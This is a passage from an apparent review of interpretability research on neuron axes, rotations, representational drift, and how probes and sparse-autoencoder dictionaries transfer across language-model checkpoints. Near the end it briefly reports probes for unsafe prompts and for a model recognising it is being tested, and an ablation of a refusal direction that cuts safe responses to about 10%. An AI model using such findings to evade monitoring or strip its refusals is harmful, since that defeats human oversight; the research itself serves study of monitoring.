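The proof gives a good reason for used axes to match, but the second conclusion doesn't yet fit the data. If brains and image networks met the assumptions, regression and soft matching should rank models similarly, but Khosla and Williams found that they don't. The networks in Brown and colleagues' study learned the same task and still had different units. Large networks often have spare units, and their layers agree only approximately, so they may be too far from the ideal case for the theorem to guarantee much. Working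 out m for a real task is also hard, so we can't easily predict how much agreement to expect.

### Describing visual neurons in words

An axis can recur without representing anything people can name. A simple formula for an oriented pattern of stripes describes many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), but vision researchers have no comparable formula for later areas such as V4. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried ordinary-language descriptions instead.

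The study covered 438 neurons from V1 and 205 from V4 in macaques. Each area had a "digital twin", a network trained to predict how the recorded neurons respond to images. The twins predicted every neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, far more than a monkey could look at. For each neuron, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. From the captions alone, Gemini then wrote a short description of what excites the neuron and what suppresses it. An image generator made new pictures from these descriptions, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

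In V4, pictures of the exciting features drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Random photographs did this for about 10%. Pictures of the suppressing features drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. In V1, descriptions of exciting features worked about as well, but descriptions of suppressing features worked for only 56% of neurons, perhaps because fine visual patterns are hard to put into words.

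*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many V4 neurons respond in a graded, roughly linear way between their least and most effective images. The neuron in the energy example whose firing rate is a + 1 behaves similarly, falling silent at one end of a variable and firing fastest at the other. A label based only on the images that excite such a neuron would leave out half of what it signals, so it is useful to describe both ends of its range.

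The high success rates come from the twin's predictions, not new recordings from the monkeys. They show that the described features are enough to produce an extreme response, but the neuron may also respond to other features. Lad and colleagues also didn't test random mixtures of neurons the same way. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that the top images for a random direction can also share an obvious property, so a language model might describe many of those directions just as fluently. Running the same test on rotated axes would show how much of the success depends on the neurons themselves.

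## 2023 to 2026: units against rotated directions in current networks

A transformer contains two kinds of unit, and in theory the axes should matter for only one of them. Each layer has an MLP, a small network that reads the residual stream h, applies a nonlinearity φ to each of its hidden neurons separately, and adds the result back to the stream. Leaving out attention and some details, the steps are:

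m = φ(W₁h), h′ = h + W₂m

The entries of m are the hidden neurons, and the nonlinearity φ gives them a privileged basis. No such nonlinearity acts on the entries of h, so changes to W₁ and W₂ can undo any rotation of h. Evidence about hidden neurons therefore doesn't carry over to the entries of h, or vice versa.

### The optimiser's part in the residual stream

Residual axes turned out not to be arbitrary in practice. Tim Dettmers had found that a few residual coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread thinly over all the coordinates, and such outliers would be very unlikely. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model.

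They measured the outliers by kurtosis. For numbers that average zero, this is the mean of x⁴ divided by the square of the mean of x². A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. If one of 1,000 coordinates is 20 and the rest are 1 or −1, the kurtosis is about 82, but a random rotation would bring it close to 3. In the real model, the kurtosis was far above 3 before a random rotation and almost exactly 3 afterward.

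Layer normalisation was one possible cause of the outliers, because it treats the coordinate axes slightly differently from other directions. But the outliers remained when it was replaced with a version that treats all directions alike. Rounding error was another possible cause, but rotating the trained model's weights hardly changed its performance. Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for computing, while the stream itself had a kurtosis of 3. When every layer had its own rotations, the outliers almost disappeared and the model performed just as well, so the special axes were apparently a side effect of training that the model didn't need.

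That left Adam, the optimiser, as the main suspected cause. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, whereas Adam divides each weight's change by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient usually is. On the first step, this makes all the changes equal in size. Ignoring signs and the learning rate, a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step of (3, 1) under gradient descent and (1, 1) under Adam. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam's step is again (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. The same gradient now gives a different step, so the result of training can depend on the axes.

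Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model with each optimiser. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value. With gradient descent plus momentum, it stayed close to the Gaussian value throughout, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps. The result is convincing for a model of that size, but they don't establish exactly how Adam aligns features with the axes. Unusually large values don't show that an axis means anything, or that another model would have a similar one.

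### Twelve language models, rotated

De Varda and colleagues looked for both meaning and recurrence. They took residual-stream activity from 12 models of up to 3 billion parameters, drawn from six families. Three were Mamba models, which use no attention. They compared each model with several kinds of target, using the match-and-rotate test that Khosla and colleagues had used on brains and vision networks. They used ten random rotations and a search for the best rotation.

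The first targets were other language models and the brain. The models processed 627 sentences that people had read in a scanner during two experiments. The brain comparison used the most reliable voxels in the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond to language.

| Target | Native axes | Random rotation | Native higher in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 of 12 pairs |
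| Brain, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 | 12 of 12 models |

Each pair consisted of Pythia-160M and another model, which in one case was a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random initialization. That pair matched better overall, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by about as much as it lowered the others. Sharing a design therefore made the models more alike without noticeably increasing the advantage of their original axes over rotated ones.

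The last targets were features that people can name, such as whether an invented word had the right ending, whether a sentence was grammatical, and how pleasant people found a word. Native axes beat random rotations by 0.018 (grammar) to 0.054 (ratings of how strongly people associate a word with each sense). The advantage appeared in all 12 models for grammar and in nine for emotional ratings.

The best rotation did better still for every model and every target. With all the language voxels included, the brain scores were:

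| Experiment | Random rotation | Native axes | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both experiments, the native axes were about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one. For other models and for named features, the best rotation was further ahead of the native axes. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

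A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks scored almost the same as the best rotations fitted separately to each task, with no task differing by more than 0.015. The tasks contain 23 separate targets, and each layer has hundreds of axes, so fitting one target rarely interferes with fitting another. The result shows that the units aren't the best axes for these features, but it doesn't identify another set of axes as the model's true one.

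### How much a small gap can show

The native axes do better in all 12 pairs of models, which is too consistent to be luck. If native and rotated axes were equally good, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries with independent pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because they all include Pythia-160M and several models belong to the same family, but the brain and feature results support the same conclusion.

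The difference is consistent but small. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of a unit's variance, and a correlation of 0.25 to about 6%. On average, labeling residual units one at a time would work only slightly better than labeling random directions. Scanner noise doesn't explain the low brain scores, because a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of roughly 0.5, judging by how well the selected voxels' responses repeated across sessions.

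The average could also hide a few good units. If 5% of the units gained 0.4 from the native axes and the rest gained nothing, the mean gap would be 0.02, the same as if every unit gained 0.02. Only in the first case would it be worth searching for the few good units.

Some evidence suggests that features are concentrated in relatively few units. De Varda and colleagues fitted linear readouts of the named features and measured the kurtosis of the readout weights, which is high when a few units carry most of the weight. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native axes than in rotated ones. They suggest that this concentration reduces interference between features, but they didn't test that explanation. An experimenter's readout may also use different units from the ones later layers rely on.

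Some of the gap could have come from the outliers that Adam produces. The first token and some final tokens had activity orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and including them inflated the results, so the researchers left them out. They also put every unit on the same scale, which should stop a few huge coordinates from dominating the rotated axes. However, when they counted only positive correlations as matches, the advantage in the second brain experiment became marginal, mainly because of one GPT-2 model whose late units all shared a strong common signal.

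The advantage mostly developed during training. In pairs of Pythia models at five sizes, it averaged 0.003 before training (not significantly different from zero) and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came late, after about 60 billion tokens. In the two largest sizes, the match between individual axes peaked early and then fell, while the similarity of the models' overall geometry kept rising. Measuring only geometry would have missed this fall.

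Adam can explain why training makes some axes special within a model, but not why two models develop similar ones. Contravariance theory predicts such a match for the hidden neurons of MLPs, though not for the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues propose that a residual coordinate may inherit the tuning of a few hidden neurons if they supply most of its input, and that Adam may encourage this by scaling the change to each output weight separately. Running the matching test on models trained with plain gradient descent would show how much of the gap depends on the optimiser.

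The native axes of vision networks come closer to the best rotation than those of language models. One suggested reason is that language forces a model to reuse the same units for grammar, meaning and reasoning. But many of the vision networks were convolutional, with a nonlinearity acting on each unit, so the type of layer may explain part of the difference.

### Subspaces that only a new set of axes reveals

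A fitted rotation can also separate whole computations, as it did in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues. To find two subspaces, each needed for only one of two tasks, they allowed three kinds of change to the axes:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each subspace has to consist of whole units.
- A rotation can mix units but has to keep the subspaces perpendicular.
- A general invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the space, so the subspaces may lie at other angles.

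Suppose one task uses the direction (1, 0) and another uses (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees away. Rotations preserve angles, so no rotation can put the two directions on separate, perpendicular axes, but a linear map that changes angles can. It describes each pattern as an amount of the first direction plus an amount of the second, so setting the first amount to zero leaves the second unchanged.

The separation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the difference is negative. If ablating the first subspace lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on its own task and 10 on the other, and ablating the second lowers it by 50 on its own task and 5 on the other, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

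| Recurrent network | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, 11 tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, 11 tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion or colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

For the 11-task networks, the scores compare two unrelated tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In the softplus networks, every method separates them. The networks in the last row did a version of the motion-and-colour task that Mante and colleagues gave to monkeys, and even a rotation fails to separate motion from colour in these networks. With the linear map, removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 points and on colour by less than 4.

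The separations are very likely real, although a flexible enough map could create one that isn't in the network. To check for this, Saha and colleagues tried random linear maps with the same amount of stretching, which scored 0.0009 on average, and maps fitted to shuffled targets, which scored 0.01. The maps fitted to the real targets also failed to separate pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, scoring about 0.05 or lower.

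In the motion-and-colour networks, a good readout was also a misleading guide to what the networks needed for the task. Regression found one direction that predicted the motion evidence (R² of 0.77) and a nearly perpendicular one that predicted colour (0.76), but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

This is a reason to be cautious about the same study's results on vision and language models, which rest on retrieval instead of ablation. The researchers fitted one subspace to an image's content and another to its artistic style, then checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared that property. In a vision transformer, the style subspace was better than the content subspace at finding images in the same style, by a factor of 1.1 when the subspaces consisted of whole units, 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. The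 results for syntax and meaning in language models were broadly similar. These results show that the information can be separated, but not that removing one subspace would spare the other ability.

They also concern the gap between the units and a fitted rotation, which is different from the gap between native and random axes. Rotations include every permutation, so a well-fitted rotation should do at least as well as the units, even when the units are far better than chance. In the softplus networks, for example, a rotation improves on the units, but the units already separate the tasks well.

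### Small circuits made of hidden neurons

The most interesting recent evidence about the hidden neurons of MLPs comes from tracing circuits, which are small sets of units and connections that each account for a particular behaviour. Many researchers built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders because they believed that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that this belief came partly from testing the wrong units. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, W₂m, whose coordinates are those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden neurons, m, of Llama 3.1 8B as it chose a verb to agree with its subject, as in "The parents are".

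They measured behaviour by how strongly the model preferred the right verb to the wrong one. Suppose this preference is 5 in the whole model and 1 when every unit under study is fixed at its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. If ablating only the circuit gives 1.2, its completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. Despite the name, a completeness near 0 indicates a complete circuit, because the units outside it contribute almost nothing to the preference.

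Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features when the neurons were chosen by the usual method. That method estimates each neuron's effect by averaging gradients over several steps, which is noisy in deep models. A newer method, RelP, holds parts of the nonlinear operations fixed for a given input and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 hidden neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as the autoencoder features.

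The neurons also had recognisable roles. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 important neurons for this question, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activity of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

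This is strong evidence that individual neurons can matter causally, and it removes one common argument for autoencoders. It is weaker evidence about the axes themselves, because the main comparisons are with MLP outputs and learned features, not with rotated copies of the hidden layer. The MLP outputs differ from the hidden layer by more than a rotation, since W₂ also reduces each layer's 14,336 hidden values to 4,096 coordinates. Even 200 neurons are too many for a person to follow easily, which is presumably why the researchers chose 23 by hand.

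Small circuits can also mislead, because a circuit can do a task well in a way that the full model doesn't. *Weight-sparse transformers* are models trained with most weights forced to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This favours the native axes directly, because rotating sparse weights makes the zeros nonzero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports circuits in which neurons and even residual coordinates match natural concepts, though the constraint makes the models somewhat less capable. A replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found several signs that the pruning used to extract these circuits gave a false picture of how the models worked.

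### Larger models share more neurons, but a smaller fraction

How often similar hidden neurons recur across models also depends on model size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They counted two neurons in different models as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron, and called the matched neurons Rosetta neurons.

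The number of Rosetta neurons grew as N^α, where N is the total number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, that 50-fold increase would produce about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of all neurons would fall to about a fifth of its initial value.

The matched neurons also became more selective as the Pythia models grew. Their output weights concentrated more on a small set of words, while the unmatched neurons showed little such preference at any size. Larger models had more Rosetta neurons for specialised material such as code and mathematics. One neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters could pick JavaScript out of a mixed collection of code almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored only 0.09, barely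 better than the 0.06 for random selection. This is one selected example, but it shows that a native axis can identify a specific kind of text accurately.

Searches for neurons that respond to a single concept do not always find them. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) examined a model for tabular data, looking for units that respond to one medical diagnosis. Even the best units were only moderately selective, and most responded to no diagnosis in particular.

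Dravid and colleagues explain the growth with a model in which features compete for neurons. A few features are very useful and most are not, with the usefulness of the feature ranked r falling as r^(−β). The best use of N neurons isolates a number of features proportional to N^(1/β). If β is 1.67, doubling the neurons isolates about 52% more features, and the rest of the new capacity makes the isolated features cleaner. The less useful features stay in superposition. The model fits both trends, but it assumes that isolating a feature in one neuron is worthwhile, so it can't explain why features favour the unit axes.

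As controls, the researchers matched neurons between untrained networks, and between trained networks whose inputs no longer corresponded. Neither control showed the same growth, so having more neurons to choose from can't explain it. But both remove the learned geometry along with the learned axes. Rotating the hidden layer of one trained model before matching would remove only the axes and show how many of the matches depend on them.

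## 2022 to 2026: drift in artificial networks

A deployed language model with fixed weights can't drift, because the same input always produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Studies of drift in artificial networks therefore compare checkpoints saved during training, models before and after further training (fine-tuning), or networks that learn one task after another (continual learning).

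Much of the change between checkpoints is ordinary learning or forgetting. In *Learning continually with representational drift*, van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) don't count such change as drift, because performance changes too.

### Many hidden layers, one output

The simplest case is again the two-layer linear network, W₂W₁x. Its second layer can undo not only a rotation of the hidden layer but any invertible matrix A:

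(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Suppose the hidden layer has two units and the network's output is their sum. Let A add the second unit's activity to the first.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Network's own readout weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Network's output | 4 | 4 |
| Output of a decoder fitted before the change | 4 | 5 |

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the full set of solutions for such networks and simulated random walks among them. The network's output stayed the same throughout, but the error of a linear decoder fitted at the start rose quickly, because the network's own readout changed along with the hidden layer and the decoder did not. Hidden activity can vary widely among solutions. For a task about a hierarchy of items, they found a solution whose hidden activity traced the outline of an elephant.

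Some solutions tolerate small random errors in the weights better than others. Such errors do more damage when the hidden activity or the readout weights are large, so both are small in the most tolerant solutions. These solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden activity. As a network moves among them, each unit's responses change, but the similarities between the hidden layer's responses to different inputs stay constant. Tolerance to noise in the inputs doesn't restrict the hidden layer in this way.

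The network's own readout also has to adjust as the hidden layer drifts. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports simulations in which continued training kept realigning the readout with the hidden layer, and the error stayed small. When the readout was frozen and the hidden weights drifted without a learning signal, performance got worse.

### What a nonlinearity rules out

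A ReLU removes most of this freedom but still allows reorderings and positive rescalings of the units. Braun and colleagues list two further changes that preserve the output. One splits a unit into two identical copies that divide its outgoing weight between them. The other adds units with no outgoing weight, whose incoming weights can take any value.

A role can move gradually from one unit to another. Suppose unit A has an outgoing weight of 1 and unit B is a spare with an outgoing weight of 0. B's incoming weights can drift until B responds exactly as A does. The outgoing weights can then shift from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) without changing the output, and A can then take on a different role. This drift is more like the reassignment of roles seen in brains than like a random rotation.

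A network's hidden activity can vary more if only its final answers have to stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

### What makes a network drift

Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using small random samples of the data, which adds noise to every update. Training corrects the resulting changes that raise the loss, but changes that don't affect the loss can accumulate. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) showed mathematically that this noise is enough to cause drift in a two-layer linear network. The drift was slower for inputs presented more often,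 as it was for familiar smells in the piriform cortex.

Inputs that a network has learned to ignore can also cause drift, according to Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*. One of the networks in that study reduces n input dimensions to the m that vary most. Once it has learned to do this, an input changes the weights W by

ΔW = ηWx₁x₂ᵀ

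where η is the learning rate, x₁ is the part of the input that the network keeps and x₂ is the part that it ignores. An input with both parts therefore disturbs the weights even though the network has nothing left to learn. If the relevant dimensions have a variance of 1 and the irrelevant ones have a small variance λ, the rate of drift is approximately

η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m)/8

Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times as fast. If m equals n, the network ignores none of its input and this source of drift disappears. Random noise added directly to the weights would instead cause faster drift as m grows, so varying m could distinguish the two sources. The formula applies to linear networks, but irrelevant inputs also sped up drift in a simulated nonlinear network that tracked a position on a ring.

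Other kinds of noise produce drift with a different geometry. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (Aitken, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds in convolutional networks with recordings from mouse visual cortex. Dropout matched the geometry of the biological drift best. It silences single units, so it acts on the native axes, unlike noise of equal strength in every direction. A good match doesn't establish that the brain does anything similar.

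In continual learning, drift also depends on how the network avoids forgetting. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an image classifier on a series of tasks using several methods. One method penalised changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, which nearly froze the representations, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Another method, replay, mixed in examples from earlier tasks. The network still performed well on those tasks, while its representations of them drifted steadily.

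Replay had the same effect in a recurrent network that learned 18 cognitive tasks. Its accuracy on earlier tasks almost always stayed at or above 95%, but the similarity between its old and new activity on a test task fell to 0.59 at the widest separation. The time courses of individual units changed more, with a similarity of 0.43.

Si and Qin then penalised changes to the image classifier's representation of the first task during replay. The network stayed accurate on that task but became worse at learning new ones. The penalty could have hindered learning in other ways, so this doesn't prove that drift itself is useful. Van der Veldt and colleagues regard drift as a by-product of learning and cite a study in which exposing mice to new environments slowed drift in the neural representation of a familiar one.

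### Python constructs in a growing code model

The most detailed record of drift in a language model comes from OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly to write code. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 Python constructs, such as the `for` loop and the function `len`, through 35 checkpoints. The checkpoints span 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate.

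For each construct, Wilam compared every hidden MLP neuron's response to the construct's first token with its response to the same token in another role, such as the word "for" inside a comment. The 5% of neurons with the largest difference, 7,373 out of 147,456, counted as the construct's carriers. To measure noise, Wilam made this comparison with two sets of prompts at each checkpoint. The two resulting sets of carriers overlapped by about 84%, compared with 5% for random sets.

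Sixteen of the constructs have positions where the grammar largely determines what comes next, such as the colon at the end of a `for` line. The model's loss at these positions had mostly stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training. Wilam then removed the current carriers and measured how much more this raised the loss than removing random sets of the same size.

| Tokens of training | Median extra loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs with extra loss |
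|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.67. The model clearly relied on its carriers by the end. It is less certain whether that reliance grew after 84 billion tokens, because the last two intervals overlap a great deal.

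The carriers kept changing for all 169 constructs. Beyond the 16% disagreement between the two sets of prompts, about 40% of carriers stopped being carriers within 20,000 to 30,000 steps at the start of this later period, and 30% still did near the end. By then, only 14% of the carriers from 84 billion tokens were still carriers. Removing that old set from the final model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random sets, a difference that was not statistically significant. It raised the loss by 0.28 nats less than removing the current set, and the interval for that difference excluded zero.

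Neurons that left a construct's set often returned to it. Of 18 million departures, 57% ended in a return, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set. But the old sets never returned as a whole, so Wilam describes a lasting pool of suitable neurons, of which the model uses a changing sample.

Wilam had predicted that the carriers would settle. To check that the method could have detected this, Wilam added artificial settling to the data. The method detected abrupt settling in 99% of cases but couldn't detect gradual settling that began at 1 trillion tokens or later. The changes in the original data were still slowing down, so a longer run might have reached a stable set of carriers.

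The cause is unclear. Frequent constructs changed as fast as rare ones, although noisy training alone should have made them change more slowly, as in the two-layer theory. The weights also moved less than they would have in a free random walk. Wilam thinks training most likely moves the model among many equivalent solutions. But the model's overall loss was still falling, so some of the change may have come from new learning. Training the same model once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one would help separate these explanations.

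The study covers one training run and compares carriers with random neurons, not with rotated directions. Smaller sets of neurons can be more stable. Wilam cites a study of subject–verb agreement in Pythia models that narrowed the important neurons to a few dozen, most of which then persisted. In another study, the neurons most important for a set of facts overlapped by at most about 10% between distant checkpoints.

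So a neuron can matter causally at one checkpoint without having a lasting role. An ablation at 84 billion tokens would have correctly identified neurons the model depended on at the time, but labels based on it would have poorly described what those neurons do in the final model.

### Reusing a probe

A probe is a readout that an experimenter fits to a model's activity, for example to detect harmful requests. Like the decoders fitted to the parietal and piriform cortex, it could go out of date.

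In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. Developers had trained one successor to follow instructions and the other on text written by a stronger reasoning model. Between base model and successor, the direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The probes' AUC, the chance that an unsafe prompt scores higher than a safe one, was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors.

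This is partly because AUC falls slowly as the signal shrinks. Suppose the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts are two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.92. If the spread stayed the same, a 30-degree rotation would reduce the gap to 2 cos 30°, or 1.73, and the AUC only to 0.89. The probes did even better than this in the reasoning models, perhaps because some of the rotation was perpendicular to their weights.

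But a probe that still ranks prompts well may need a new threshold. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these requests.

Probes can also remain useful as pretraining continues. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will succeed at a task. A probe fitted to an 8-billion-parameter model at 400,000 training steps still had an AUC of 0.74 when the model reached 2.6 million steps.

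How much a direction moves depends on the stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In the Olmo models, the probe directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 across the stages after pretraining. Between the base model and those stages, the similarity was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, which correspond to angles of about 44 and 34 degrees.

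### Reusing a feature dictionary

The directions learned by a sparse autoencoder form a dictionary of features, and fitting a new dictionary for every model takes a lot of compute. *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that dictionaries trained on two base models worked almost as well in the corresponding chat models as dictionaries trained on those chat models. A dictionary from a third base model, Gemma v1 2B, did not transfer.

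A dictionary can still reconstruct a model's activity accurately when its features have changed meaning. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature Drift* that dictionaries trained on base models reconstructed chat models' activity only 7% to 8% worse, and most of that loss came from the switch to chat text. But where the base and chat models' activity differed most, only 10% to 50% of the active features were the same.

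They looked more closely at refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Of the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model, only five were among the top 64 in the base model. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while a direction built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. A label written for the base model could therefore miss a feature's role in refusals.

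High similarity between raw activations can hide such changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on several tasks. Activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but for one task the similarity between the dictionary's feature values fell to 0.557 in a late layer. A large component that never changes can produce this gap. For example, the patterns (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but if a dictionary treats the constant 10 as background, they share no active features. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), dictionaries trained on a base diffusion language model transferred to the instruction-tuned version at every tested layer except the deepest.

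Refitting a dictionary doesn't always restore what it could do before. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studies Pythia-160M as it is repeatedly retrained on text generated by its earlier versions. Fine-tuning the dictionary largely restored its reconstructions, but information that a few features had carried remained spread across more features.

Researchers can also fit one dictionary to several checkpoints together. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) did this with crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features but give each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied a similar idea to the weights that turn Pythia-160M's final activity into word scores. A dictionary fitted only to the last checkpoint failed on early ones, while a joint dictionary worked on both. The joint dictionary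 needed separate weights for each checkpoint, so a feature could keep its identity as its direction changed during training.

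## 2025 to 2026: subspaces that depend on the input in language models

Further training can make a probe or a feature dictionary out of date. Both can also fail in a model whose weights stay fixed, because some features need more than one direction and some directions seem to change meaning with context.

### Days of the week on a circle

The day of the week is the standard example of a feature that one direction can't hold. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped sparse autoencoder directions that pointed in similar ways and looked at the activity each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the seven days in calendar order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. With the days equally spaced, an idealised circle has these coordinates:

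| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

On the first axis alone, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value. With both axes, adding three days is a turn of 154 degrees from any starting day, so adding three days to Friday gives Monday. On a line numbered from 1 to 7, the same sum would exceed 7. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use circles like these for calendar arithmetic.

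Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A location is reducible if its latitude and longitude vary independently. The two coordinates of the circle for the days of the week are uncorrelated but not independent. If the first coordinate is 1, for example, the day is Monday and the second coordinate must be 0.

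The circle still lies in one fixed plane, so it is a problem for a list of single directions but not for a list of fixed subspaces.

The curve between the days is also easy to over-interpret. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth loop through the average activity for each day in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activity around the loop at constant speed in layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Small changes to the activity had the least effect at the seven days and along lines running outwards from them, like the spokes of a wheel. Removing the weekday words from the output scores weakened this pattern but didn't eliminate it. Moving around a loop fitted close to the output produced smoother changes.

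Several results count against the suggestion by Engels and colleagues that points between two days represent the time of day. 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, clock times shifted the activity by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activity along the loop barely changed the hour the model predicted, whereas an equally large move off the loop changed it by one or two hours. In about 50,000 excerpts of ordinary text, the activity formed seven clusters with little between them.

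The circle therefore looks more like seven separate states arranged in a ring than a continuous scale. Clustering would describe it at least as well as fitting a curve would.

### When true and false change sides

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each followed by one of the two possible answers, and fitted a readout φ that separated true answers from false ones. The margin for a question is

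φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)

If the true answer scores 2 and the false one −2, the margin is 4. A negative margin means the readout gives the false answer the higher score.

In the simplest test, the user said it was opposite day and the model gave two wrong answers. The readout then ranked false answers above true ones, even on new questions. A direction for "ethics" reversed in the same way.

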